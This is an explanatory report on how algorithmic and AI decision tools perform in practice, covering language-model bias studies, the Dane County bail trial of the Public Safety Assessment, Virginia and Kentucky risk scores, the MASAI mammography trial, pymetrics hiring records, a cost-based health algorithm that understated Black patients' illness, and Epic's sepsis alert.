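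Untidy text can also change a model's answer. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four models whether a passage supported a stereotyped conclusion about one of two people, then added typing errors, slang and missing punctuation. At a realistic level of errors, the combined changes flipped 12.3% of decisions by Llama-3.1-8B (2024), 6.3% by Qwen3-8B (2025), 2.1% by GPT-5.4 (2026) and 1.8% by Gemma-4-12B (2026). Most flips went from "neither person" to one of the two. Researchers who audit models often use one LLM to check another's answers for bias, and on untidy text this method will find bias too often.

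Differences between models can be much larger than any of these effects. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party would be fully compensated. When the prompt did not present the adviser as an attorney, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. That gap of 96 percentage points is far wider than the gap of about 22 points between New York's strictest and most lenient bail judges, although the two questions differ. Respectable legal theories support either answer about contracts, but a company that buys one of these systems is also choosing a legal philosophy, probably without knowing it.

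On other questions, models from different companies agree too much. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by models from ten providers and measures systemic exclusion, which occurs when an applicant is rejected everywhere. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten when their decisions are independent, compared with half of applicants when all ten use the same rule. The rate of systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Part of this inequality came from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Post-training was associated with better selection on education and skills, but it also made models 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. Discrimination by human employers has varied much more from firm to firm, so an applicant whom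 one firm treated unfairly had a better chance at the next.

The experiments also differ in which models they tested and whether they included people:

| Experiment | Models named, with year of release | People who judged the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran, war crimes appeal | GPT-4o (2024) | 31 federal judges |
| *Silicon Formalism*, car accident | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 61 federal judges |
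| Bessis and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5.2 (2025) | participants in an earlier study |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | ten models | none |
| Wodziński and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick (2025); GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6-27B (2026) | 35 clinicians |
| Rozado | 20 models | none |
| Wu and colleagues | o3 (2025) and others | human players |

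Newer models do better on some of these tests and worse on others. The order of evidence affected GPT-5.2 less than GPT-4o, but Wu and colleagues found that newer and larger models formed stronger stereotypes during the hiring game. Greater ability may contribute to this, since a model that quickly finds patterns in mathematics or code can also find them in four or five random hiring results. All of these studies date from September 2026 or earlier, so they do not cover the models companies released that autumn. An organisation that replaces its model with a newer one therefore can't assume that the old test results still hold, whether they were good or bad.

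## Field trials of algorithms in courts, clinics and hiring

Simulations on past cases, such as the New York bail simulation, usually assume that everyone follows the algorithm's rule, but in practice a court or clinic gives the algorithm's output to a professional, who can ignore it. The output often includes a value judgment as well as a prediction, because somebody has to decide how high a risk justifies bail or a biopsy. Even a good decision may not change the outcome. Researchers can test all of this together in a field trial, where professionals have the tool in some real cases and not in others.

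### The Public Safety Assessment trial

The Associated Press (2019) described a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The presiding official said it was a close call, then released him without cash bail, in line with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

The PSA scores each arrested person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of committing a new crime. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policies and resources to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without payment). A county more concerned about unnecessary cash bail could get a more lenient recommendation from the same scores.

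From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court and the lawyers saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world experiment of its kind, since earlier studies of how scores affect judges had used observational data or hypothetical cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. An earlier version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the counts:

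| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In the trial, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The 70% figure is often misreported as the rate at which judges followed the PSA. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not the recommendation was shown, whereas the PSA recommended it in 36%.

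Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error they counted. One kind was releasing someone on a signature bond who was then arrested for a new crime. The other was imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond.

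### How the design deals with missing outcomes

Selective labels leave the number of needless bail decisions unknown in both halves of the trial, but randomisation still reveals the difference between them. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either gets one (a clean release) or gets needless bail. Chance assigned the cases, so apart from sampling error such people are equally common in both halves. Therefore

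change in needless bail = −(change in clean releases)

Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the tool, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 180 are arrested again and 570 are not. In 1,000 cases with the tool, the judge also releases 750, but 170 are arrested again and 580 are not. The judge has made 10 fewer mistaken releases and 10 more correct ones, and so must also have made 10 fewer needless bail decisions. The tool has prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many of the 250 bail decisions in either group were needless.

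This reasoning requires that the tool affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A defendant who hears the judge cite the PSA, as the man in Dane County did, might behave differently because of it, though a large effect seems unlikely. The reasoning also requires that seeing the PSA in one case not affect the judge's decision in the next. If a judge learned how the PSA tends to score defendants and applied that in the half of the hearings without it, the tool's effect would look smaller than it was.

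Judges made every decision in the trial, so the accuracy of the PSA alone can only be bounded. Among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the two disagreed in 284. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so the outcome is on record. If a quarter of those people were arrested again, the PSA would have been wrong about 146 of them and the judge about 49, a difference of 97 errors. In the other 89 cases, the judge imposed bail against the recommendation, so the outcome is missing. Even if the judge was wrong in all 89, the PSA would still have made eight more errors overall. That margin could be due to chance, but the example shows that the bounds can be narrow when disagreement is limited. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow them further by combining both halves of the trial.

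One study found that following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in every case would have led to substantially more needless bail, with no clear reduction in mistaken releases. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, but that result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad a needless bail decision is compared with a mistaken release. If the two are equally bad, the PSA was clearly less accurate at predicting violent crime, but for new crime of any kind it was clearly less accurate only among non-white arrestees. The judge was clearly better on new crime only if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release, and on violent crime only if it is at least 0.35 times as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none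 at which the PSA was clearly better.

### Why the recommendations changed so little

Greiner told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly. Greiner and a co-author, Kosuke Imai, argued that recalibrating it could fix this. That would help only if the scores separated people by risk. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this in the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, where they found that the share of people who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. A higher threshold would therefore reduce the number of people given bail without doing much to improve the choice of who gets it. The comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so the scores may separate the whole population by risk somewhat better than these results suggest.

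The full trial also found that the PSA influenced decisions but not outcomes. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Of all people in the trial, 28% of the PSA group and 27% of the others were arrested for a new crime. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

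Griffin and colleagues suggest that cash bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, requiring cash bail from another 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5 would prevent less than one new crime per 100 people, which a trial of this size could not detect. This can explain why crime did not fall, but not why the judge's accuracy did not improve, because Ben-Michael and colleagues scored each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond.

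### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Without randomised groups, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff at which the recommendation changed. These two groups are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative to prison received one.

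Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for the scores with those who were not, before and after the reform. Low-risk people received shorter sentences and high-risk people longer ones, leaving total incarceration unchanged. They found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the scores rate them as risky, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the reform, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that such leniency may look like poor prediction in simulations like Kleinberg's, which would then overestimate the benefit of using an algorithm. This seems right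 for sentencing, where blame matters. It is less certain for bail, where the law gives judges a narrower aim, although they may dislike jailing teenagers there too. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences fell on average. One explanation is that the score protects judges politically, because a judge who releases someone rated low-risk can point to it if that person commits another crime.

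*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change to bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw a prediction of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the risk. Decisions without money bail then rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, measured against the trend in high-risk cases. Because judges already had the predictions, the increase suggests that they were responding to more than information about risk.

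Some of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some judges had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. The recommendation also raised lenient bail by about 15 percentage points for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, even though the prediction for them was obvious. This fits the theory that a recommendation protects judges from blame, though the data do not record their motives.

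A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, since some people given money bail pay it and go free.

### Reviews of studies without randomisation

Most evidence from courts is weaker than these studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of people were incarcerated without a tool, the first ratio would imply about 30% with one. If 30% reoffended, the second would imply about 27%. These would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues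 rated the strength of the evidence as low.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), describes a study of more than 60,000 people in *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*. The study found that money bail became less common after the North Carolina county adopted the PSA in 2014, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. But the county also trained its staff and changed related policies, so the results cannot be attributed to the PSA alone.

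### Mammograms and job interviews

Some of the best results for AI come from breast cancer screening. In 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the software's output and decided whom to recall.

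Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. The false positive rate was nearly the same (1.5% against 1.4%), and radiologists made 44% fewer readings. These figures leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because women with a clear scan do not get a biopsy. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore include cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, and the trial did not establish whether AI screening saves lives.

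In MASAI, unlike in the bail trial, the software also determined how much attention each scan received, so its effect did not depend entirely on radiologists changing their minds.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start a job and were 17% more likely to still be employed there after 30 days. The trial reversed the roles Meehl had expected, in which people collect the facts and formulas combine them. It is good evidence for automated interviews, but not for letting an AI choose whom to hire.

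### Do overrides add information or bring bias back?

In the bail trial, the judge's overrides were useful to the extent that they corrected the PSA's needless recommendations of bail. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues separated cases by whether the PSA recommended bail, they found no sign in either group that showing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly. Their best policy would show the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, and would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

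Overrides do worse when the rules are better. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied became less accurate by overriding the algorithm. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li similarly found that managers who more often hired against the recommendation of a job test ended up with employees who left sooner. The researchers found little sign that these employees made up for their shorter service with better work.

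Virginia's judges showed both legitimate aims and apparent bias when they departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were more lenient than the recommendations implied to defendants who were young, married or employed, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Racial disparities did not grow detectably across the state, but they did in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. A single error rate for all overrides would not distinguish leniency towards young defendants from harsher sentences for Black defendants.

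Professionals can also trust a tool too much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) warns that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence of over-reliance in courts so far. Organisations also cannot rely on their staff's impressions of whether a tool helps. The AI Frontiers article cites an experiment by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster.

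### What a trial at one site cannot show about later cases

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with people arrested elsewhere or five years later. The 1,891 bail cases came from one county and one judge, and another judge might use the same advice differently.

Even if everyone responded in the same way, a change in the mix of cases could change the result. Suppose a tool prevents four errors per 100 high-risk cases but causes one error per 100 others. In a county where 20% of cases are high-risk, these effects cancel out, and a trial would show no net effect. In a county where half are high-risk, the tool prevents a net 1.5 errors per 100 cases. Researchers could predict this difference by reweighting the results for each kind of case, but a trial with fewer than 2,000 people gives imprecise estimates for small groups. Reweighting also fails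 if concept shift changes the tool's effect on each kind of case.

The tool may change too. The same PSA scores may lead to different recommendations under another county's policy, and a hospital that updates its mammography software no longer uses the version the Swedish radiologists tested.

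## What records of deployed systems show

Hospitals and employers often adopt a decision rule without a trial. Wong and colleagues note that many health systems install sepsis alerts without even testing them on their own patients. Researchers can still compare the software's recorded scores with what happened later. These records may cover millions of real decisions, far more than the trials did, but they usually lack a randomly chosen comparison group handled without the tool. Researchers have studied three of these systems in detail: a job-screening service, an algorithm that picked patients for extra care, and Epic's sepsis alert.

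### Job screening by pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. The records cover almost 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each position, the company trained a rule to tell the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job apart from those of random people in its database. The rule recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The other 41.8% of applications probably went no further, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read.

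The rule therefore learned to recognise people who resembled existing staff, whether or not they would do the job well. If past managers had favoured one group, and its members tended to play the games in a certain way, the rule could repeat that preference. Pymetrics knew of this danger and tried to remove group disparities from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint for this purpose.

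### The four-fifths test

US regulators look for discrimination in hiring by comparing selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. A position shows "adverse impact" if the ratio is below four-fifths and the gap is too large to be chance. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, the statistical part of the test is

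*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p* is the selection rate of both groups together. The gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in size. Suppose a position recommends 58% of one group and 44% of another, a ratio of 0.76. With 30 applicants in each group, *z* is only 1.1 and the position passes. With 300 in each, *z* is 3.4 and it fails.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, and the company's own researchers had reached the same conclusion from pooled data. But the regulations apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues could run the test for Black applicants at the 772 positions where enough people had stated their race, and 136 positions failed. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since hundreds of tests will produce a few significant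 results by chance alone. After a correction for this, 82 positions (10.62%) still failed for Black applicants, and 5.32% of positions failed for Asian applicants.

The failing positions drew a disproportionate number of applications, including about 26% of those from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, estimates that 40,000 more applications from these two groups would have advanced if they had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as applications from the most successful group.

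The summary explains the difference between the two results with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the disparities cancel out. In the real data, dilution probably matters more than cancellation, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Suppose that ten positions attract equal numbers of applicants and each recommends 60% of white applicants. If nine recommend 57% of Black applicants and the tenth recommends 36%, the tenth has a ratio of 0.60 but the pooled ratio is 0.92, so an auditor who pools the data will miss the disparity in the tenth. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the city's guidance illustrates the audit calculation with data merged from several employers.

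Distribution shift may explain why models that had passed the company's checks failed in use. A developer can equalise selection rates only among the people in its own data, and those who later apply for a particular job may be different. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the development records that could confirm this.

Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The records contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't show how much of the gap is error or whether the algorithm was more biased than recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues mention an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That figure is lower than 10.62%, but the invented applicants were equally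 qualified by design, and pymetrics's real applicants may not have been.

### Rejection by every employer

Most people in the pymetrics data applied for only one position, but 522 applied for exactly ten. About 4% of them, or roughly 21 people, received no recommendations. The same was true of 10% of those who applied for four positions.

Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if every position decided independently. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would happen to about 3% of people who made four applications and 0.02% of those who made ten. These figures are rough because some positions are stricter than others, so Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. The observed share of people rejected everywhere was still higher than expected for every number of applications.

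Occasionally two employers used the same model, but few people applied to both. More often the models differed but gave similar weight to the same game results. pymetrics stored and reused those results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could be judged on the low scores in every application during that time.

This is how consistency, a merit within one office, can become a problem across many. Suppose that each employer's score for an applicant contains an error shared by all employers, with variance *σ*ₛ², and an independent error of its own, with variance *σ*ₒ². Over *k* employers, the variance of the applicant's average error is

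*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₒ²/*k*

If employers' errors in rating an applicant are entirely independent and typically 10 points in size, the average error over ten employers is typically about 3 points. If the errors are entirely shared, the average remains 10 points however many applications the person sends. A firm that replaces several inconsistent recruiters with one rule removes the noise between them, but if all firms adopt the same rule, an applicant whom it underrates is underrated by all of them.

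Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. They show that rejections in Kline's experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's applicants did not differ in ability, the most obvious reason for human recruiters to agree. Real applicants do differ, so even recruiters who never spoke to each other would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The excess in the pymetrics data may therefore reflect both shared errors and correct judgments about people who suited few of the jobs.

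The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, as if each had applied for every position, which would be impossible with human recruiters. Each of the 939 people with results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In practice, though, people apply for only some positions. When the simulated applicants chose only from positions connected to their own by shared applicants, they had to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

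### The defence of shared algorithms

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the harm from shared algorithms is smaller than it seems. Their main point is that the number of jobs determines how many candidates go without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Under a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second firm hires the next, and so on. The fear that every firm will reject the same person assumes that firms hire everyone above a fixed score, and in that case separate algorithms look better only because they create more jobs.

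Separate algorithms can also exclude people whom none of them rates as the worst. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people. A given candidate ends up without a job under two of the six possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the chance is one in three either way. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm puts some social group at the bottom. But they argue that investigators may find discrimination more easily when they have only one algorithm to examine.

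Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate judgments contain more information than one shared judgment. In an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, a shared algorithm is more accurate than either of two firms' own methods, so each firm prefers it. Yet the two people hired can be worse on average than if the firms had judged independently. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical.

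Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs is a good reason not to read the 4% figure as an increase in unemployment, because Bommasani and colleagues recorded who passed the screening, not who eventually found work. The argument is less reassuring about who bears the mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond when a candidate gains experience or qualifications, and they call a system that forwards the same scores from firm to firm a caricature. But pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so a new qualification would not have changed those results for most of a year.

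### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and it referred those in the top 45% to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

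Among patients at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much a patient would cost the following year, a proxy label for how much care the patient would need.

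The software predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked its calibration against cost, the target it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and mistrust can keep people from getting care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

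The researchers estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the target was total cost and 26.7%, nearly twice the share, when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second test is a better guide to what a developer could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance.

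Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost has a drawback if the purpose is to save money. The patients whom the cost algorithm ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by predicted illness. The developer's choice to predict cost was also unsurprising, since these programmes exist partly to reduce costs, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

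Doctors made most of the final decisions and could have corrected the bias, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced, a difference that chance could easily explain. Changing the prediction target would have done much more than the doctors' review did, since choosing the same number of patients by predicted chronic illness would have produced 29.2%.

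After the study, Obermeyer's team began working with the developer on a solution, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that no longer using cost as the only target reduced the bias by 84%. This research result does not show how many hospitals changed their software.

### The first version of Epic's sepsis alert

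Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression built on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 on more than 38,000 admissions to their own hospital from 2018 and 2019.

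Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, with an alert at any score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of admissions but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Doctors had treated 60% of those missed patients promptly anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the kind of case where an alert could help. Nurses responding to every high score would have had to examine 109 patients for each one they found who would develop sepsis within four hours.

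Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score that was supposed to alert the doctor. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the team's leaders, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question.

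The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study that supports this explanation. The model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they had received treatment. Its alerts are of little use as early warnings if they depend on a clinician already suspecting sepsis.

Epic disputed the 2021 results in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before use. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The AUC would have been the same, because it does not depend on a threshold. The researchers'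 threshold of 6 was also within the range that Epic recommended.

Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The number is right, but it is about one in 38 flagged admissions, and staff would have had to pick those patients out from the rest. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the alert was associated with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients. A model that ranks patients poorly might still save lives by prompting staff to check them more often, but an association at one health system is weak evidence for that, because care may have improved for other reasons at the same time.

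### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic exposed the same model to a sudden distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

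Part of the increase came from covariate shift, because hospitals cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The departure of healthier patients cannot explain all of it. Even if all 953 patients who were triggering alerts had stayed, the fall in total patients from 10,159 to 6,634 would have raised the share to only 14%, and the number of alerts also rose by 43%. COVID-19 patients may have resembled sepsis patients in the records, which would be concept shift if the same readings now meant a different illness. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

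### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model made of many small decision trees. Hospitals could retrain it on their own patients, and it no longer had the main faults researchers had identified in the original. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues that found different thresholds at four health systems also ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits, and the new version did better at every site. It still performed well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis.

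Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining and without showing the scores to staff. They found that the result depended heavily on how they counted:

| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | first | 0.76–0.83 |
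| Michigan, 2018–2019 | first | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | first | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, same visits | second, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, one score per hospital stay | second, not retrained | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, repeated scores during the stay | second, not retrained | 0.62 |

The usual method of evaluating sepsis alerts takes one score from each stay, which is the highest score in the hours just before sepsis for patients who develop it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This leaves out false alarms that sepsis patients triggered earlier. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. At a threshold of 25,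 this gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the usual method.

Many hospitals silence repeated alerts for a patient to reduce the burden on staff. In a simulation with eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. The same software can therefore be fairly accurate or nearly useless depending on a hospital's alert settings, and a hospital that relies on the published AUC may not notice.

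The records show little sign of racial bias in the new version. Wong and colleagues found that no group's results were much better or worse than expected from its rate of sepsis. In Boston, the AUC was 0.84 for white patients and 0.89 for Black patients. It differed more by age, at 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who are ten times as likely to develop sepsis.

Epic reports that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Evidence of a fault in the first version had already been published.

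### Causes, missing outcomes and closed systems

It is hard to separate a working system's predictions from its effects using its records. A sepsis alert, for example, may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so the alert may make itself more likely to be counted as correct. To check for this, they compared sepsis rates before and after the hospitals adopted the new version and found no significant change. That makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had already used the first version for years, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

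Unrecorded outcomes are a harder problem. An untreated patient with sepsis counts as healthy under the same definition, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. In the hiring data, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Even the better target in Obermeyer's study has a similar weakness, because doctors can record a chronic illness only in patients they see. If Black patients get less care, some of their illnesses will be missing from the records too, and the true disparity may be larger than the measured one.

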